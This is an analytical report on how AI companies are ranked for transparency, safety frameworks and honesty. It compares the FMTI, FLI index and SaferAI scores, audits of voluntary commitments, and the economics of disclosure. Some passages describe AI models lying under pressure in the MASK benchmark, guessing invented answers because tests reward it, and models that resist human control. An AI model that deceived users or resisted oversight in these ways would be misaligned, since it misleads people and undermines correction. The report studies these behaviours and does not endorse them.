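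Scores under this method depend heavily on wording. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two more checked everything. Unlike the FLI panel, they published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so companies and readers can dispute any of them.

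Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon and Microsoft (18% each), Nvidia and xAI (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. They calculate that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 51%. So the low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, but every company could do much better by copying its competitors. Individual scores may be out of date, because some companies have since rewritten their frameworks and the Future of Life Institute mentions a SaferAI update from July 2026.

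Stelling and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. A company can earn points for setting danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to be useful. It can also ignore its own framework without losing points. For example, xAI's framework says the company will share evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Breaking that commitment did not lower its score, because SaferAI assumes companies will do what their frameworks say.

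### Where the three rankings disagree

Only five companies appear in all three rankings.

| Company | FMTI, December 2025 | FLI index, July 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last among these five companies in every ranking, and the order differs only among the other three. The correlation between two sets of scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect proportion, is 0.93 for the FMTI and the FLI index, 0.87 for the FLI index and SaferAI, and 0.68 for the FMTI and SaferAI. Five companies are too few for these figures to mean much. Without xAI, the correlation between the FMTI and SaferAI drops to 0.40.

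The agreement is also less independent than it seems. In its safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied. For current harms, it uses two sets of model tests from Stanford CRFM, which publishes the FMTI.

Differences in scope explain the largest discrepancies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three in the FMTI, appear in neither of the other rankings, so a customer choosing between IBM and Anthropic can compare them only on disclosure. DeepSeek scored 32 in the FMTI, more than twice xAI's 14, but ranked below xAI in the FLI index. Both results are reasonable because the two rankings assess different things. DeepSeek revealed more about its model, but xAI has published a safety framework and DeepSeek has not.

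Rankings sometimes disagree because they are based on different evidence. The FLI panel gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. The FMTI team would have excluded those reports because they did not come from the company, and SaferAI would have excluded them because they are not part of the framework.

Weights matter most when companies' scores are close. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the FLI panel puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how Meta will monitor its models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it discretion. However, Google DeepMind scores seven points higher on measures to reduce risk, and it would narrowly lead overall if those criteria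 counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%. Because the 65 criteria involve judgement, a one-point lead is no reason to think that Meta's framework is better.

The grades for safety frameworks are the most directly comparable, because both groups used the same set of indicators. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, a failing mark in most schools, while the FLI panel gave it a B-. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the panel had a later version of Anthropic's framework. But that version had a weaker pledge to pause development, which one reviewer sharply criticised. More likely, the two groups had different ideas of what a good framework looks like. SaferAI compared Anthropic with the nuclear industry, while the FLI reviewers may have been comparing it with Mistral, even though FLI asked them to apply absolute standards.

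### What disagreement does to incentives

Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for longer. Fund managers choose shares using ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, which several agencies publish. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, according to *ESG In Corporate Filings* (2022), which cites an earlier version of the study. At 0.38, one agency's ratings account for about 14% of the variation in another's, and at 0.71 for about half.

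Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (agencies assess the same thing in different ways), 38% to scope (agencies cover different topics), and 6% to weights. Scope probably accounts for a larger share among AI rankings, because the FMTI and SaferAI aren't meant to measure the same thing. The small share for weights suggests that the FMTI's disputed equal weighting may matter less than how scorers judge each answer, except where companies have nearly equal scores.

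"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave on specific topics. The FLI index seems vulnerable to this, since the same experts may grade a company in several domains and decide how much each piece of evidence counts. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may be better in all five, or reviewers who admire its research may be more generous about its governance. Each reviewer's individual grades would help to distinguish these explanations.

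More disclosure may not bring the rankings closer together. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) cites 2022 research that found ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, because they interpreted the same results differently. If AI companies published more about their safety tests, reviewers would have more to disagree about, but their disagreements would at least be about evidence.

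When rankings disagree, a company that wants a better reputation can't easily tell what to change. Meta could gain points in the FMTI by describing its training data, in SaferAI's ratings by making firmer commitments, and in the FLI index by no longer enforcing its non-disparagement agreement. Firmer commitments would probably help with the FLI panel too, but describing the training data would do little for Meta outside the FMTI. A company with a limited budget will be tempted to make the cheapest change, and rewording a policy costs less than changing how managers treat critics. California law makes rewording somewhat riskier, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. That is a small sum for Meta, and what counts as a violation is still unclear.

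Disagreement also weakens the penalty for a bad score, since a company can usually find another ranking in which it does better. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nonetheless oppose a common standard for ESG ratings, because it would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage work on better ones. The argument is at least as strong for AI, where the rankings are only a few years old and a company would find it much easier to tailor its documents to one set of criteria than to three. Publishers could reduce the confusion without merging their criteria by giving the overall score less prominence. For example, Z.ai's overall D- hides the difference between its C- for current harms and its F for governance.

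## How a company's honesty has been measured

None of the main rankings grades honesty separately, mostly because honesty is harder to score than disclosure. A researcher can score a disclosure from the document that contains it, but to score honesty, the researcher also needs to know what was true and what the company knew when it made the statement.

Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and outside scientists later show that it can. The announcement was a lie if the company's own tests had found the danger, and a mistake if they had missed it. Only the company's internal records can show which it was. A company can even be dishonest while telling the truth, if it denies that its model is dangerous while believing that it is, and that belief turns out to be wrong.

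Promises are even harder to score, because nobody can tell when a company makes one whether it will keep it. A company may sincerely promise to publish its test results and change its mind a year later. If it announces the change openly, it is still honest under the definition used here, so a scorer has to follow each promise through every later version.

Researchers have dealt with the missing evidence in four ways. Some list incidents, some audit promises, and some compare companies' claims with the published evidence. Others test the honesty of the companies' models, which is easier to measure than the honesty of the companies but distinct from it.

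### Lists of incidents

The simplest method is to list every case in which a company seems to have lied, misled people or broken its word. Stein-Perlman began doing this in July 2024, with a page of "integrity incidents" on AI Lab Watch. He had planned to add an overall comparison of the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in his general judgements, especially those he could justify to readers. He also thought it was easy to read too much into the length of a company's section.

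When a reader asked what it meant that Google DeepMind's section was short, Stein-Perlman advised reading only a little into it. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the people around him knew more about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked more in public and made more commitments. He considered this good, but it gave them more chances to break their word. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety. He warned readers not to conclude from this that xAI was trustworthy.

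A list of incidents can mislead because it doesn't show how many promises each company made. Suppose one company makes 50 promises that outsiders can check and breaks 5 of them, while another makes 4 and breaks 2. The first company looks worse on the list, with 5 entries against 2, even though it broke 10% of its promises and the other company broke 50%.

Rates are fairer than counts, but they have their own problems. They are imprecise when a company has made few promises. A company that broke two of four promises could have an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, while one that broke five of 50 could have a rate from 3% to 22% (95% confidence intervals). Calculating a rate also requires someone to find every promise the company kept, which is dull work and rarely makes news. Companies can also lower their rates by making easy promises. If the company that broke five of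 50 promises made and kept 50 trivial ones, its rate would fall from 10% to 5%, even though it had still broken five.

A company can also shorten its list of broken promises by keeping former employees quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a critical dossier, describes agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign since at least 2017. Those who signed gave up the right to criticise OpenAI for life, but refusing meant risking the loss of equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, so most people probably signed. Any list that relied on former staff would have missed whatever these people knew about broken promises.

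OpenAI withdrew these terms in May 2024 and released former employees from them, except where an agreement bound both sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents giving OpenAI wide powers to take equity back. He may have signed them without noticing what they allowed. Outsiders could read the documents and interview former employees, but their only evidence of what Altman knew was his own statement and his signature.

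Campaign groups also compile lists, which tend to include weaker evidence. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects broken promises, inconsistent statements and "shifting baseline tactics" by AI companies and their leaders. An inconsistency need not be dishonest. For example, the Future of Life Institute records that Altman urged the US Senate in 2023 to require licences and outside audits for AI, but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He may have said what was convenient each time, or he may have changed his mind in those two years, as many people did. To call this dishonest, someone would have to show that he did not believe one of the statements when he made it.

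### The White House commitments

An audit of promises avoids part of the counting problem, because it starts with a fixed list of promises and applies the same questions to every company that made them. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine others had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do.

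Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before.

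These figures are the share of indicators for which the researchers found public evidence, not the share of promises that each company kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored the same as one that left them unprotected.

This probably explains much of the study's worst result, an average of 17% on the security of model weights, with eleven companies scoring zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it, but they reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could presumably disclose something.

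The method also awards points for promises that a company had no opportunity to break. Companies averaged 92% on a commitment on watermarks and other labels for AI-made audio and images, but half of them did not make models that generate audio or images and received the four points anyway. Those four points were more than a third of Palantir's total of 11. All 16 companies also earned a point for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

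Companies did not lose points for contradictory conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they credited any constructive step to treat all companies alike. The rule is consistent, but a company could satisfy it with one good project while doing harm elsewhere.

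It is also somewhat unclear which models the companies' promises covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4. The version that eight more companies signed in September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. A company whose models had never passed the threshold in the text it signed could reasonably say that its promises did not cover them.

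Vague wording also made the scoring less reliable. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 76%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a kappa of roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the 2025 FMTI. So although both teams used only company documents, it was harder to judge whether a company had kept a promise than whether it had disclosed a fact.

The two studies also rank companies very differently. IBM scored 95 points in the FMTI but 53% on the White House commitments, while OpenAI scored 35 points in the FMTI but came first on the commitments. Klyman and Bommasani, who lead the FMTI, also worked on the commitments study, and the scoring works in much the same way. The difference comes mainly from the questions. The White House commitments cover safety tests and cooperation with governments, on which OpenAI publishes a lot, and hardly cover training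 data, on which it publishes little.

Wang and colleagues did not score the part of their study that comes closest to measuring honesty. Eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publicly releasing material about its models, but the researchers thought the promise required sharing more than what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. The commitments were loose enough to allow several readings, so neither claim is plainly a lie. Anthropic had a web page listing each of its commitments next to the actions it had taken. The researchers recommended this format to other companies, but noted that it shows only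 Anthropic's view of its own record.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to audit, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts, companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

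The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, and it gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. By March 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

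Twenty companies had signed by then, including some that the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added to the original list just before the deadline. In November 2025, eight of the twenty had still not published anything, so there had been no visible progress since March. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai. When the Future of Life Institute checked again in the summer of 2026, Z.ai and Mistral were about 16 months late.

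Z.ai and other Chinese companies face binding national rules, including security assessments before release, and the institute suggests that this may be one reason why they make fewer voluntary commitments. But Z.ai did make the Seoul commitment to publish a framework. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", which would explain why the company has not published a framework but not why it promised to. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies submit a framework to regulators. It may therefore have written one, but the Seoul commitment was to publish it.

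The Midas Project's letter grades reflect both whether a document exists and whether it fulfils the company's promise. Anyone can check the first in a few minutes, but the second takes more judgement. A B- for Anthropic might mean that the company left out part of what it promised, or that it included everything but in rather vague terms. The Midas Project complained about vague thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

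### Broken, openly revised and quietly revised promises

If an audit's only possible results are "kept" and "not kept", very different kinds of conduct get the same result. A scorer needs to make at least the distinctions in this table.

| What the company did | Example | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Left a promise unfulfilled | Mistral and Z.ai have not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul | Look for the document |
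| Revised a promise openly | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own in February 2026 and published its reasons | Read the company's explanation |
| Revised a promise quietly | xAI removed a commitment to outside tests of its safeguards in August 2025 | Compare the old and new texts line by line |

Stelling and colleagues made this kind of comparison when xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks during the SaferAI study. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it "may" show qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify".

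Google DeepMind made similar changes. Its earlier framework named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, while the new one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The earlier text gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the new text has no number. Google DeepMind announced the new version as a strengthening of its framework, which was partly true because it added sections on manipulation and on models that resist human control. But the announcement gave readers little reason to look for weakened commitments.

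Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its wording without changing what it does, or even tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public text. It may also have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. They criticize both companies for not providing a list of changes with reasons, which would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which is why its revision counts as open. But a company that drops a promise when it becomes difficult to keep may still have misled people if it gave no hint at the start that it might do so. Employees may have joined, and customers may have signed contracts, because they believed the original promise. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's leaders expected to keep the pledge when they made it.

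Rankings of companies' policies make the problem slightly worse, because a company gets credit as soon as it makes a promise and keeps that credit even if it later changes its mind. In an incident list, the same promise can only count against the company. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, October 2023) scored six companies' policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Anthropic came first with 82%, partly because it was the only one that had published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly.

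### Comparing claims with evidence

A researcher can examine companies' factual claims instead of their promises, and ask whether the published evidence supports them. Stein-Perlman did this on a second website, AISafetyClaims.org, which covers companies' claims that their models lack dangerous abilities. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results indicated safety. This problem was worst for biological weapons and hacking.

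Stein-Perlman's example for OpenAI, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, was the model o3. OpenAI stated that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test almost too easy to be informative, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability, and they certainly didn't rule one out. OpenAI did not explain how it had reached its conclusion or what result would have changed its mind.

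Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic seemed not to have got the best performance out of the model on at least one test. If so, the result was weaker evidence of the model's limits than the company claimed.

These criticisms are specific, and readers can check them against the companies' reports. But an unsupported claim may still be true, because a company may have good evidence that it hasn't published. When the evidence concerns biological weapons, the company has a good reason to withhold some of it. The method can show that readers have no good grounds for believing a claim, but not that the company disbelieved it.

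The companies then changed their claims. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might help extremists create biological weapons. They argue that their safeguards prevent this by blocking dangerous answers and stopping thieves from copying the model. This position is more candid than the earlier one, but it is harder for outsiders to assess because it depends partly on the security of model weights, about which companies publish almost nothing. Stein-Perlman last updated AISafetyClaims.org in September 2025, so it does not cover the models companies sell today.

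*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, suggests that poorly supported claims are common. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a set of model tests run at Stanford. It found that 38% of the claims were well supported and 20% had no adequate support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. The figures describe the documents as a group and do not rank companies. Some of the documents came from a university, so weak support is not necessarily a sign of corporate dishonesty.

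Counting how often a company mentions responsible AI is a much cruder check of its honesty. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) announced a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The researchers read the makers' websites and technical documents, and also questioned the chatbots. Only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or anything similar on their websites. In the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, terms for responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words, or one in 25,000.

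The researchers examined texts and chatbot answers but did not observe what the companies did, so the study doesn't really support the university's description of the results as a gap between what companies say and what they do. An engineer can describe a test for racial bias in detail without using the term "responsible AI". A chatbot's account of its own training is also poor evidence of how its makers trained it, though the university took the chatbots' vague answers about fairness and democratic values as a sign that these principles played no part in their training. DeepSeek and xAI made no claims about responsible AI on their websites, so their conduct could not have contradicted such claims.

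### Public messages and political conduct

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare companies' words directly with their actions. It found that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, based largely on what those companies do about legislation. The details are less uniform than this overall finding suggests.

The reviewers contrasted Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with its parent company, Google. Hassabis has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and the reviewers found Google largely uncooperative on policy. Both men may have said what they believed. If so, a scorer would have to decide which of them speaks for the company before calling it inconsistent.

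Musk, xAI's founder, has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, and he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The company itself has been silent on most policy questions. That silence is a gap, but it fits poorly with a finding about "reassuring" messages from leaders, since Musk's have been among the most alarming in the industry.

The reviewers were harshest about OpenAI. They criticised it for opposing SB 53, a later Californian law, for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that fights what it considers burdensome regulation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up the fund, which has raised more than $125 million. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any such group, and OpenAI has since endorsed the Illinois bill. The criticism over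 SB 53 also conflicts with the sheet the institute gave reviewers, which lists OpenAI as having taken no public position on that law.

The finding does not mention Anthropic, although the institute's sheet on the company describes a similar gap, with public warnings that have grown sharper while its safety commitments have weakened. The reviewers may have been more lenient because they thought Anthropic's engagement with legislation was generally positive. But the institute campaigns for AI legislation, so it would naturally see opposition to a bill as a sign of bad faith. Someone can sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that a particular bill is badly written. To show hypocrisy, the reviewers would need evidence that a company says one thing in public and another in private, such as letters from its lobbyists that contradict its press releases.

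### Testing the model instead of the company

Researchers can get much closer to the missing third piece of evidence, what the speaker knew, when the speaker is a model. They can ask a model the same question many times in different circumstances and compare its answers, which they can't do with a chief executive.

Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the MASK benchmark in 2025 to test whether AI models lie. Testers ask a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put it in a situation where a false answer would be convenient, for example by asking it to write on behalf of a company that has something to hide. They count an answer that contradicts the earlier one as a lie, and a belief that was wrong from the start as an error of knowledge, which affects a separate accuracy score. The Future of Life Institute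 uses tests from the Center for AI Safety that include "honesty under pressure", but these are only part of one of its nine indicators for current harms.

The test's weak point is that responses to pressure are hard to interpret. A model that plays a dishonest spokesman at the user's request may be following instructions, as an actor does, and some people would not call that lying. The testers also infer the model's belief from its answers to neutral questions, which might depend on the wording too.

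NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests something closer to factual accuracy. Its auditors ask chatbots about false claims circulating online. For each claim, they write a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request worded as if from someone who wants to spread it. Until August 2025, NewsGuard published only combined results. It then began naming the chatbots, which turned the audit into a ranking.

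That audit gave each chatbot 30 prompts based on ten claims, so one bad answer changed a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points, and a ten-point gap between two chatbots was a difference of three answers. Also, a chatbot that repeats a false story it found on a website is mistaken rather than dishonest. A third of the prompts tested whether the chatbot would help someone spread a falsehood, which mainly measures resistance to misuse.

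Even a perfect test of a model's honesty would be weak evidence of the company's honesty. Customers pay for accurate answers, so a company has a commercial reason to make its model truthful whether or not its managers are honest. That reason does not extend to admitting that the company missed a deadline for publishing a safety framework. Questioning the model is unlikely to uncover such omissions, because it usually has no information about unpublished test results or board discussions. A company that trains its model to admit uncertainty has shown, at most, that it cares about one kind of honesty and has the resources to pursue it.

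### Why scoring rules encourage guessing

Scores also affect how developers train their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that models invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

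Suppose two models take a 100-question test that gives one point for each correct answer. Each can reliably answer 60 of the questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model guesses on the other 40 and scores about 64, with about 36 false answers. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60, so it ranks lower even though it gave no false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would score about 28 and the second would still score 60.

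Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and a model has probability *p* of being right. A guess then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is zero, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. When *c* is 3, the model should answer only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such a threshold in a test's instructions and setting the penalty to match. A developer who wanted a high score would then have to train the model to judge how likely its answers are to be right.

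Most scores for companies follow the rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In the White House study, for example, the researchers deducted no points for false claims. Deducting points would work only if someone had a reasonable chance of discovering that a claim was false. If a false claim gains a company one point when nobody notices and loses it four when somebody does, a company that cares only about its score benefits on average from making the claim whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five.

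## How a published rank puts pressure on a company

Companies lose most of their points in a transparency ranking by not disclosing information. They may also lose customers, staff or political support, depending on how people interpret the silence. Economists have a well-known argument that people should assume the worst.

### Why silence should look bad

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the argument to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and to a similar result that Paul Milgrom published the same year. Suppose sellers know how good their products are, buyers do not, and any seller can prove its quality for free. The best seller will do so, because otherwise buyers would assume it was average. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers are worse, so the best of those has the same reason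 to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller is silent.

Suppose, for example, that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay each firm what they believe its quality is. If no firm disclosed its quality, buyers would pay each one the average, 50, and every firm above 50 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then pay the remaining firms 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 would disclose too, and so on down to zero.

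Now suppose that disclosing costs 20. If firms below some cut-off *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2, so buyers pay them *t*/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off earns the same whether or not it discloses, so *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. Firms below 40 therefore stay silent, and buyers correctly value them at their average quality of 20.

The cut-off rises when some buyers are inattentive. If half the buyers ignore disclosure and pay a firm the same whatever it publishes, disclosing brings in only half as much but still costs 20. The condition becomes (*t* − *t*/2)/2 = 20, and the cut-off rises to 80. If that half instead reads disclosures but assumes that any silent firm is average, worth 50, the cut-off rises only to 60.

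When the inattentive buyers ignore everything, the cut-off is 2*c*/*a*, where *c* is the cost of disclosing and *a* is the share of buyers who pay attention. A ranking can raise *a*, because people who would never have noticed that Midjourney publishes nothing about its training data can easily notice a score of zero. If disclosing costs 20 and a well-publicised ranking raised *a* from a half to three quarters, the cut-off would fall from 80 to about 53, even if the ranking contained no new facts. But a high enough cost can keep firms silent even when many buyers pay attention. With half the buyers attentive, a cost of 25 is enough to silence every firm.

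Competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits strongly discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Wan and colleagues mention one lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company that paid for its data has less to fear from describing it than one that copied books without permission.

In this variation, a company with no legal excuse for silence loses less by staying silent, because other companies have one. Suppose that half the firms, good and bad alike, face such expensive lawsuits that none of them will disclose, while the rest still pay 20 to disclose and all buyers pay attention. Buyers can't tell why a given firm is silent, so they value every silent firm at the same average, which is about 43 instead of 20. The firms without lawsuits now disclose only if their quality is above about 63, compared with 40 before. This effect may partly explain why eight of the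 13 companies in the FMTI scored zero on the properties of their training data.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unravelling, and AI fits them badly. One is that quality has a single, well-defined dimension, but a buyer may care about a model's accuracy and not about its carbon emissions. Another is that sellers know their own quality, but a company that has never tested whether its model helps with hacking has no results to disclose. Strict disclosure rules might even discourage it from testing. Economists have made the same point about drug companies, which might run fewer studies of side effects if they had to publish them all.

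A disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who all avoided discussing long-term harm, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, the AI company with the safest model might hesitate to publish a figure that made people nervous about chatbots in general.

The most serious gap is that most answers in the FMTI are self-reported. In the economic argument, a seller can prove what it discloses, so a bad firm cannot pass for a good one. If a weak company can publish the same answer as a strong one, buyers have less reason to reward the answer, and therefore less reason to punish a company for not giving it.

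Companies often stay silent even when an official has checked the facts. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections resulted in a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, which fits the argument. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were countersignalling, or showing confidence by not bothering to advertise. Customers who already think highly of a company may not hold its silence against it.

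### Who might react

Wan and colleagues find that companies focused on business customers disclose more than the others. The four such companies in the 2025 index (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged about 29. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model has good reason to ask where the training data came from, because it may have to answer to its own regulator or customers. Unlike an ordinary user, it can also refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer.

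However, the pattern depends on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which scored far higher than Amazon, the fourth company in the average. Amazon scored 39, slightly below the average for all 13 companies and below both Google and Anthropic. All four companies wrote their own reports, but that cannot explain the three high scores, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and scored close to Amazon. IBM and Writer did benefit from the rule that gives points to companies whose customers hold the usage data.

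Even if business customers cause the difference, they may be reacting to documents rather than ranks. A buyer's lawyers can ask IBM for its data sources without knowing that the FMTI exists. In that case, IBM's score of 95 is a by-product of pressure it already faced, and publishing the score adds little pressure. Purchasing records would be better evidence than the scores, especially if buyers had begun to write FMTI indicators into their contracts.

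Consumers have less use for most of this information, and they rarely see it when they choose a product. OpenAI's FMTI score, for example, does not appear when someone signs up for ChatGPT. Restaurants again show how much this matters. In San Francisco, researchers worked with Yelp, the review site, to add official hygiene scores to restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. The city had already measured hygiene before Yelp displayed the scores, so the main change was where people saw them.

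Skilled staff may have more influence than users, because they are scarce and competitors want to hire them. Law schools show how recruits can force an organisation to take a ranking seriously. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) recounts that the schools at first denounced the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. But applicants and employers found the rankings useful, so the schools began to do things that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was unclear.

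In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from lifelong promises not to criticise it, which suggests that an AI company also worries about its reputation among staff. But those contracts put employees' own money at risk. A researcher choosing between Google and OpenAI would probably care much less about a six-point difference in disclosure. The FLI index includes the treatment of whistleblowers, which should matter more to such a person, though the overall grade combines it with many other measures.

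Investors can react quickly to ratings that are built into their investment rules. KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that rated companies' social and environmental conduct, sold its ratings to fund managers. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) reports that 15 of the world's 25 largest institutional managers used KLD's research and that more than $10 billion was in funds based on it. KLD's downgrade of Coca-Cola in 2006 led the pension manager TIAA-CREF to sell over $50 million of the company's shares, a tiny fraction of Coca-Cola's value.

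It is harder for AI rankings to put pressure on a company through its investors. When Wan and colleagues wrote the 2025 edition, OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world, so a pension fund that disliked OpenAI's score had no listed shares to sell. Investors may also prefer secrecy. A full list of training data is useful to competitors and people who might sue, as well as to the public, so a shareholder could reasonably regard a point awarded for publishing one as bad news.

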